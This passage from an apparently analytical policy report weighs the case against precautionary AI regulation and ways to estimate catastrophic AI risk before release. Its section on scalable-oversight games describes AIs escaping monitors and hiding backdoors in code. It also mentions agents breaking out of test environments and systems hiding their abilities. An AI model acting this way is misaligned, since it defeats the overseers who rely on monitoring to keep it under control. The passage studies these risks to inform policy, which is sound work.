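The elections improved the prospects for regulation. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November but not the full text. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. It would also let states keep laws stricter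 than the federal one. Technology companies want a single national standard, so this change removes one of their main reasons to support the bill.

Democrats have not agreed on how to proceed. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a special committee on AI, but some future committee leaders want to keep the subject in their own committees. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has promised an ambitious AI agenda in January. Cruz still hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

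They will need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, about 31 House Republicans. The Associated Press reports that President Trump prefers to let companies police themselves and has resisted anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market.

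## The case against precautionary limits

Bans, approval rules and emergency orders can keep useful software from people who need it, and opponents of precautionary limits think advocates give this too little weight. Most opponents accept that advanced AI could do serious harm. But they argue that waiting also kills people, that restraint in one country lets another take the lead, and that nobody can foresee a technology's harms well enough to forbid them in advance. They also argue that lawsuits and private certification can make developers careful without a permit system.

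### The cost of delay

After Congress tightened the drug law in 1962, the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law caused most of the fall and that patients lost more from it than they gained. Other economists dispute how much of the fall was due to the law. But Peltzman's side has a good point that officials face more public blame for approving a harmful drug like thalidomide than for holding back a good one, because the patients it would have saved never learn that it exists.

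Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Although his earlier work did much to draw attention to the risk of human extinction, he now rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die within a few decades.

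His simplest calculation makes four assumptions:

- Only the interests of people who are alive today count.
- Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left.
- If the launch succeeds, medicine brings everyone's yearly risk of death down to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. A person who always faced that risk would live for another 1,400 years on average.
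- If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

If the chance of failure is x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure, but the result depends heavily on it. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, so that they had 60 left rather than 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

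The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it is easy to misapply to a temporary ban, which would only postpone the launch. Bostrom therefore uses his next model to work out how long to wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk.

Suppose a launch today has a 20% risk of failure, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, to 18%. But someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 80% chance of succeeding. That is also a loss of about 2 points, so launching now and waiting a year are about equally good for that person. Bostrom's exact formula gives a wait of 8 months.

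The formula also implies a level of risk at which the waiting should stop:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. With a 10% reduction each year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. With a 50% reduction each year, p* is about 3%. So if the launch can be slightly delayed, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 19%, or to 3% if safety research is going well. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, p* is still 69%, because waiting then makes the launch very little safer.

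Other assumptions change the answer too. The table starts from the same 20% risk. All rows but the last come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last applies Bostrom's formula to his shorter life expectancy.

| Assumptions | Best time to wait |
|---|---|
| Research removes 10% of the risk each year; success gives 1,400 years | 8 months |
| The same, but research removes 50% of the risk each year | 2.6 years |
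| The first case, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| The first case, with the discount, and life after a successful launch twice as good | No wait |
| The same as the row above, but each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before | 1.1 years |
| The first case, but success gives only 60 years | Nearly 11 years |

Even the last of these waits is short compared with a permanent ban. But most of the debate is about waits between zero and 11 years, and the choice among them depends on assumptions about life after superintelligence that nobody can check beforehand.

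### A short pause just before deployment

Bostrom recognizes that a steady rate of safety progress is unrealistic. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their work, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In one version of his model, research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the system already exists and carries a 20% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, the combined length of the two fastest periods.

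His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then be ready to pause before they deploy it widely. A pause today would add less safety per month than a pause at that later stage, and people might conclude it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered.

Bostrom also models a developer who doesn't know how risky its system is and can test it repeatedly along the way. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the decision in every scenario he tries, because the developer launches sooner after a run of passes and later after a run of failures. He adds that this works only if the people in charge act on the results. Others want a regulator mainly because a company in a race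 may ignore a bad result.

The paper is a much stronger argument against a long ban than against examining a powerful system before its release. Bostrom says that a rule allowing deployment once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, though it would be hard to write the standards precisely enough. He also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. For example, work could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, faster chips could pile up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends, or a temporary halt could become permanent. He insists that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

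### Future generations and consent

Häggström's first objection in *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and many living people care about that. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a short online commentary, also describes this omission as one of the biggest weaknesses of Bostrom's paper.

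Suppose a person values humanity's future after the present generation at ten times what a successful launch would be worth to everyone now alive, and believes that later generations would lose nothing from a delay. If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, the highest risk she should take falls from about 19% to about 2%. An earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), likewise found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should be willing to accept a higher one.

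In the discussion under the online version of his paper, Bostrom says he treats the view that only living people matter as one part of a "moral parliament", which gives weight to several ethical theories. He does not claim the view is true, but thinks it is worth working out what it implies. He also argues that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they weighed the interests of everyone who might ever live. One critic replied that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for the slimmest chance of immortality. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to base the decision on this view alone.

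A related problem comes from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the share of humanity that can expect to die. His arithmetic therefore treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of one person in five. Hardly anyone would launch a machine that was certain to kill a fifth of humanity, even though the survivors could carry on. A defender could say that killing people for certain is a different kind of act from taking a risk. But then something besides life expectancy matters, and the model leaves it out.

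Häggström's other objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that most people would think the question absurd if they were offered a thousand years of life at a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He has no survey to show this, but there is some evidence in his favour. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this position, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding.

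Bostrom answers that in his comparison the patient makes the final decision, and that a patient can still use an analysis of the odds. This is a fair defence of writing the paper, but the comparison still fails, because a patient decides only for himself and a decision to launch advanced AI would apply to all eight billion people. As Bostrom points out, an old or sick person has reason to want the operation soon, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a better surgeon. He thinks that giving more weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. That may be true, but many poor and sick people also have children, and nobody has asked them whether they want an earlier launch.

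The figure of 170,000 deaths a day is misleading for most releases, because they don't involve a superintelligence that might end ageing. A 60-day review of the flaw-finding model from our earlier example would allow whatever harm the model could have prevented in that time, which could still be serious.

### Restraint in one country

A ban in a single country is hard to defend even on precautionary grounds, because a less careful developer elsewhere may carry on. If American companies are six months ahead and the United States stops them for two years, a foreign competitor that keeps working will overtake them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

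Bostrom describes the leading developer's advantage as a small number of months. The developer could use those months for extra safety work and still be first. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it can last no longer than the lead, and in his models the best pause is often more than a year.

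*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the final climb to superintelligence takes 18 months at full speed, racing ends in a global catastrophe 80% of the time. If both sides keep to a pause instead, the risk is 6.7% with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. These figures are not forecasts, because the model's danger levels are assumptions. But people who fear losing the race may have even more reason to fear the race itself if they believe the danger is anywhere near this large.

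In the same model, such an agreement would be hard to sustain because computing power continues to grow during the pause, so the follower would need less and less time to catch up if the agreement broke down. Catching up would take 12 months at the start and less than 6 after two years of compliance. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating faster each year. In the baseline case, the agreement can support reviews only until about month 19 of a planned 36-month pause.

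*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium, because the first country to build a superintelligence wins nothing if nobody can control it. Bostrom can imagine the United States and China suspending large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. But the two governments would have to agree about the danger, since a leader who thinks his own engineers can control the system will still want to build it first.

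The competition argument is also stronger against some rules than others. It is strong against a long American ban on development. An approval rule for releases would do less damage, because a company could keep training its next model while examiners tested the present one, though it would lose revenue in the meantime. Foreign companies selling the same service in the United States would need approval too, although a foreign model with downloadable weights would be harder to keep out. Politicians who say that any binding rule would give China the lead need to explain how a 30-day review would do so. The argument is weakest against a power to halt a model, which places no burden on companies until an official uses it.

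### Learning from observed harm

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, set out the best-known general case against precaution in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that society should let people try new technologies and deal with problems as they appear, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. His favourite example is the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration said that private companies should take the lead in electronic commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. Nobody at the time could have written a sensible approval rule for search engines or online maps, and requiring proof that they were safe might have prevented both.

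The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives money from technology companies, opposes applying the precautionary principle to AI. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its analysts Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin propose an "innovation principle" instead. They argue that most innovations help society and carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage innovation and add guardrails where real problems call for them.

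The history of AI already offers one example that supports the case against precautionary limits. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The company released the full model that November, after reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". GPT-2 could hardly hold a conversation compared with later models. If lawmakers had written a law around the fears of early 2019, officials would have spent years guarding against the wrong things, and they would probably not have thought of agents that break out of a test environment and attack another company.

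This is also a stronger argument than Sunstein's point that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option. Steel could answer Sunstein by wording the principle more carefully, but that doesn't help a regulator who can't predict the harm.

Learning from experience works best when accidents are frequent and small. Cars crash every day, so engineers can compare thousands of crashes, find the faulty part and fix it. The same method works well for many faults in a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers, but badly for rare disasters. If the flaw-finding model's weights were published and it had a hypothetical 1 in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would most likely go ten years without causing one. A regulator who waited for evidence of harm would probably regard that decade as proof that the release was safe. The absence of visible harm would be even weaker evidence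 of safety if a system was hiding its abilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell mocking a similar optimism about superintelligence, which he compares to driving towards a cliff and trusting that "we're bound to run out of gas before we get there".

Thierer leaves room for precaution against harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and ITIF's principle assumes risks that people can reverse. They disagree with Häggström about whether advanced AI belongs among the exceptions. Thierer and ITIF want a compelling case that it does before governments impose limits, while Häggström wants the developer to make the case that the risk is small. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an observed harm, so by Thierer and ITIF's own standard governments should now respond to it, although a response to a break-in at one company need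 not involve a licensing system for everyone. Thierer and ITIF also have good reason to support compulsory incident reporting, since nobody can learn from harms that companies keep secret.

### Lawsuits and private certification

One way to make developers careful without precautionary limits is to let victims sue. A developer that knows it will pay for the damage its model does has a reason to prevent that damage, and no official has to work out the right precautions in advance. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than a regulator could, and badly when they can't pay for the harm they cause or when victims are unlikely to win a case. AI developers plainly do know more about their risks, but a firm worth $1 billion has no more to lose from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one, and nobody would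 be left to sue after human extinction.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed combining liability with certification. The government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and participating developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when a customer misused their models. The certifying bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and the government would supervise them to stop them from competing on leniency.

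Ball's reasons differ from Thierer's. He thinks that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and that society has a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse. His list of useful safeguards includes giving the government access to models for national security tests before deployment. But he doubts that a single regulator could keep up. Rules based on the amount of computing power used in training missed the first "reasoning" models, which were clearly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. Developers also change their models almost weekly. He would therefore certify companies and their practices rather than individual models.

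Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack on hospitals using the flaw-finding model would do $5 billion of damage, that the courts would make the developer pay for all of it, and that certification costs $10 million a year. If only vetted partners have the model, the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year and the expected damages are $5 million a year, so the company saves money by staying out of the scheme. If anyone can download the weights, the chance is 1 in 50 and the expected damages are $100 million a year, so the company saves money by joining. The scheme thus attracts the developer whose release is more dangerous, which is desirable if the certifier is strict. But a strict certifier might refuse, since Ball acknowledges that developers of open models can't guarantee several of the safeguards on his list. The company could then publish the weights uncertified and risk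 having to pay damages.

That freedom is the proposal's main weakness as a defence against catastrophe. A developer that is small, reckless or confident of winning its lawsuits has little reason to join. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their customers do, protection from liability is also worth little, and few will pay for a certificate. And if the certifier makes a mistake, the hospitals lose their claim against the developer and can sue only the gang. The protection doesn't seem to cover harm that a model does on its own initiative, so a developer would presumably remain liable for that and have some reason to keep its agents under control.

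Ball's scheme would be quicker to change than pre-release approval and harder for one hostile official to abuse. It could also exist alongside an emergency power to halt a model. Certification would handle everyday standards, and the government would deal with any developer that stayed outside the scheme and built something dangerous. This might work better than a licence for ordinary misuse, but it has the same weakness as liability when it comes to loss of control, because no payment afterwards could make up for the worst outcomes.

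### The Trump administration's policy

American federal policy follows the opponents of precaution in one important respect, by not requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. The executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of voluntary early access to the most capable models, and it expressly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

If the developer of the flaw-finding model took part in the examination, government testers might find that the model can shut down a hospital in an afternoon. Under the text of the order, the company could have declined the examination, and it would still decide whether to repair the model, offer it to fewer customers or release it as planned. The government's interventions in several releases that summer suggest that a company may feel less free in practice.

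Agencies kept the testing framework they built under the order secret, which weakens the policy even by the standards of people who dislike regulation. Ball wants certifying bodies to compete openly over methods, and Thierer wants society to learn from experience. Outsiders can't do either with tests they can't see. An unpublished framework also leaves a company guessing what would satisfy officials, which is one complaint opponents make about licensing. The practices for AI agents that three agencies issued in October are public, but they are only advice, so each developer decides how much to follow.

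On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It adds review inside and outside the company, which could help if directors are willing to overrule a chief executive who is eager to launch. The company still chooses whether to release its model.

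Like Ball's proposal, both arrangements are voluntary, but unlike his, they don't protect developers from lawsuits in return for submitting to examination under the order or hiring an auditor under the accord. A developer that refuses faces no greater liability than before. The main reasons to take part are to protect its reputation and stay on good terms with the government. These may be enough for six famous companies with a great deal to lose, but they are weaker for a little-known new developer, and they could weaken for the famous companies when a competitor is about to release something better.

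## Can the risk of catastrophe be estimated before release?

Much of the argument over precaution depends on estimating the risk of events that have never happened. Bostrom calculates waiting times from an assumed 20% chance of failure. Wasil and colleagues would cap the risk of widespread loss of control at 1 in 100,000, and the FRONTIER Act would have verifiers weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Analysts can now make rough estimates for some kinds of misuse, but nobody has produced an estimate for loss of control that deserves much trust.

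### What a thorough analysis contains

Nuclear engineers had a similar difficulty in the 1970s. They needed to estimate how often a reactor core would melt, but hardly any had. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks a rare accident into steps common enough to study separately, such as a pump failing, the backup not starting, and an operator misreading a dial. Engineers estimate the probability of each step, given the ones before it, and multiply these probabilities.

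*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) turns this method into a procedure for general-purpose AI. A neural network has no mechanical parts such as pumps, so assessors start from a list of the system's characteristics: what it can do, what it knows, which tools and networks it can reach, and which parts of society it could harm. For each one, they ask what would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while everything else stayed the same.

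Risk analysts look for harms that come from a model's skill and harms that come from its incompetence. They also trace each chain of events in both directions. For a model that finds software flaws, working forwards from its skill at writing exploits leads to a gang that uses them to attack hospitals. Working backwards from a region without functioning hospitals might reveal a risk that a hacking test would miss, such as a security team using the model to write a repair that crashes every hospital's computers on the same morning.

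Assessors then assign each scenario to a likelihood band, which usually covers a factor of ten, and to one of six severity bands. They work separately at first, compare their reasoning where they disagree, and keep the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. A table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of killing at least 20 people scores 4, while a chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million of killing at least 500 million people scores 6.

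The procedure has two faults that are easy to repair. Its summary gives the highest risk level rather than a total, so a model with fifty routes to disaster can score the same as a model with one. Its likelihood table has no band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, which is where aviation's limit of 1 in a billion falls. As Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge, checking whether an estimate for an unprecedented event is sound is much harder than fixing these faults. Koessler and Schuett doubt that event trees are enough on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve economic and political reactions as well as technical failures.

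### Nine models of cyberattack

The most detailed attempt to quantify AI-enabled harm comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage done by a success.

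In an invented example, 100 gangs each attempt 5 attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed and each success does $3 million of damage, so the expected damage is $30 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 gangs, 8 attacks, 3% and $3.5 million, the expected damage more than triples, to about $101 million, even though no single factor grows by more than 60%. A test that measured only whether AI makes individual attacks more successful would miss most of the increase.

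Murray and colleagues took their starting values from the period before criminals used AI much. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve a given task from two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts estimated these changes for one of the nine scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models in place of the experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated damage above the starting level.

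The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts tended to predict a lower total risk than the humans, and with more confidence. The gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. A safety analysis should err toward overestimating risk, so language models don't yet look like a good substitute for human experts on the most dangerous systems.

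Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Another reason not to apply the numbers directly to a release is that the models assume attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, which fits downloadable weights better than a service for vetted partners. The models also use hacking tests to estimate the success of phishing, because no suitable test of persuasion was available.

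Heavy reliance on expert judgement is hard to avoid because there are few past cases to count. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgement too. But nuclear experts understand the physics of the technology they are judging, whereas Ziosi and colleagues find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in AI.

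### A worked event tree

An event tree for the flaw-finding model can show where the earlier estimate of 1 in 1,000 per year might have come from. In this example, only vetted partners have access to the model, and the harm is an attack that shuts down all the hospitals in a region. The percentages are invented, and each is the chance that a stage happens within a year if the stages before it have happened.

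| Stage | Low | Best guess | High | Total yearly risk if only this stage varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang gets access through a partner's account | 5% | 10% | 20% | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 |
| It gets around the refusals | 30% | 50% | 80% | 1 in 1,667 to 1 in 625 |
| It finds a usable flaw in widely used hospital software | 20% | 40% | 80% | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 |
| The attack shuts down the region's hospitals before anyone contains it | 1% | 5% | 50% | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100 |

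The best guesses multiply to 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The four low values give about 1 in 33,000 and the four high values about 1 in 16. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, as Murray and colleagues did. A computer draws a value for each stage from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to show how much the results vary.

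The simulation can make the range of results look too narrow if it draws each value independently. A model that is better than expected at finding flaws is probably also better at spreading through a network, so high values for the last two stages tend to occur together.

The last column shows that the total depends most on the fourth stage. If the other stages stay at their best guesses, the total exceeds this example's risk tolerance of 1 in 500 only when the chance in the fourth stage is above 10%. Another month of testing the refusals would not change the decision, because even a chance of 80% at that stage would keep the total within the tolerance, at 1 in 625. The company would learn more from a drill on a copy of a hospital network.

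The best guess can also be misleading. Suppose the analysts give the low value for the fourth stage a 3 in 10 chance of being right, the middle value 5 in 10, and the high value 2 in 10. The average is then 12.8%, and the total risk is about 1 in 390, mostly because of the possibility that hospitals are nearly defenceless. That is over the limit, but a developer that reported only its best guess of 1 in 1,000 would pass. Since the expected number of deaths depends on the average, a law that sets a numerical limit should require developers to report the average as well as the range.

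### How much risk other industries accept

The example used a tolerance of 1 in 500 for convenience, but that would be very lenient by the standards of older industries. The American benchmark for nuclear reactors is one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. It supports a broader goal that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set in 1986, which is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident.

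Aviation's one in a billion per flight hour applies to each kind of catastrophic failure. Engineers arrived at it by allowing one catastrophic accident from system failures in 10 million hours and assuming that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail that badly. AI developers would have to divide their tolerance among scenarios in the same way. (People sometimes quote a much looser American limit of 1 in 100,000 per hour. That figure resembles the Federal Aviation Administration's target for fatal accidents in private flying, rather than its design rule for airliners.)

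British regulators use two limits on risk. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator for workplace safety, explained them in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is normally intolerable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

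For an accident that kills 50 people or more, the same guidance suggests an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 per year. The hospital attack's risk of 1 in 1,000 is five times that limit, so a British inspector applying it would refuse a release that our invented tolerance allows.

To apply the ALARP rule to a safeguard, suppose the attack would kill 200 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, which means 0.2 expected deaths a year. A monitoring service that halves the risk would prevent 0.1 deaths a year. British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so the service is worth about £200,000 a year. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the company has to buy the service at any price up to about £2 million a year.

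The rule is attractive for AI because it is often easier to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk than how large the whole risk is. But it gives odd results when the risk is human extinction. Reducing that risk from 2 in a million to 1 in a million saves an expected 8,000 lives, worth £16 billion even without the factor of ten. Almost any safeguard that achieved this would count as reasonably practicable, so ALARP would require a developer to do almost everything it could.

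### Why physicists could rule out a burning atmosphere

Häggström's example, the first nuclear test, is the best-known case in which scientists analysed a risk to the whole world before taking it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air that would spread around the planet. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found this very unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the test.

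Nuclear fusion could spread through the air only if it produced heat faster than it lost it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy, but the electrons in the hot air also radiate energy away. The three physicists calculated both rates at a range of temperatures. They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate they called extravagant. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

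The margin was smallest just above 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. Only a bomb far larger than any under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. The physicists found that the electrons would also lose energy by scattering light, which widened the margin.

No part of this argument required a probability. The danger had one mechanism, which was subject to conservation of energy, and where the physicists didn't know a value, they could assume one worse than the truth. Nitrogen also behaves the same whether or not someone is studying it. The physicists still called for further work, as Häggström points out, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

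The nearest equivalent in AI is to show that a model can't perform some essential step. If it can't write a working exploit, the hospital attack has almost no chance of succeeding with its help, and uncertainty about the other stages hardly matters. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this kind of argument for a low estimate. It would have been easy to make for GPT-2. But the argument fails once a model acquires the missing ability, so it is hardest to make for the systems that most worry people.

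### Measuring loss of control with games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to use experiments to calculate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. One plan for keeping control is to have a trusted AI supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and so on. The researchers asked how often this would work.

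They turned supervision into games between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it, and had language models of different strengths play both sides. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the Guard's score in a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal, and wins 1 game in 11 when it is 400 points behind. The study measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It then fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each game. From these lines, it estimated how well the best chain of overseers would do against a system 400 points above the first overseer.

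| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

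The success rates generally fall further as the gap grows. The result for Debate looks much better than the rest, but it should be compared with the 50% a judge would get right by guessing at random.

Adding overseers to a chain doesn't always help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose the Guard and Houdini are equally good at the game at equal general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. A Guard overseeing a Houdini 400 points more able then succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead gives the Guard a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps both succeed 58% of the time. The plan therefore depends on finding forms of supervision that favour the supervisor, which is useful to know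 even if one doubts the exact numbers.

Engels and colleagues propose calling the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the bomb project. Compton supposedly approved the first test after learning that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below a certain limit. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and put the limit at 3 in 100,000, while the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported it as about 3 in a million. The 1946 report contains no such probability, and the number may never have existed.

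The idea behind it is still useful, but the constant measures the risk from a single attempt. As with Häggström's 2% per release, the risk accumulates over repeated attempts. If each new generation of AI carried an independent 10% risk, the chance that people had lost control would be more than 50% after seven generations.

The 9.4% success rate in Wargames is not a reliable estimate of humanity's chance of keeping control. In that game, each side submits a list of actions for five simulated months, and a third language model writes what happens and decides whether the AI escaped. The third model repeatedly invented a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, whom the AI tries to manipulate, and she appeared in 12% of the stories. Stronger Houdinis (the AIs trying to escape) did hardly any better than weak ones. The low success rate may therefore depend as much on the kinds of stories the third model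 tends to write as on how hard it is to prevent an escape.

The other games are also imperfect measures of risk. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their programs worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The debaters always argued against each other, whereas two advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. Real operators could also limit what a system can access and combine several checks, neither of which is possible in these games. So the true risk could be higher or lower than the games suggest.

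Even with better games, the answer would depend on extrapolating well beyond the data. The best-known scaling laws in AI, which relate a model's performance to its size and computing power, have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that they are observed regularities which may break down beyond current experience. The trends for oversight are based on far less evidence, from models that date from early 2025 or before. They are a reasonable basis for a guess about the next generation of models, but a superintelligence would be much more capable than any tested system.

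### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A calculation of a tiny risk can be wrong because someone made a mistake in it. To account for this, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg define the total risk in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) as the calculated risk times the chance that the argument is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000,000. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 100. The total is

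0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in 1,000,000. Ten of the eleven parts come from the possibility of a mistake. If the analysts refined their calculation until it gave 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million.

The flaw in a risk estimate may be in the underlying theory, the model of the situation or the arithmetic. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of the lithium in it as practically inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The same laboratory had earlier calculated correctly that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but its scientists could not tell from the calculations alone which one to trust.

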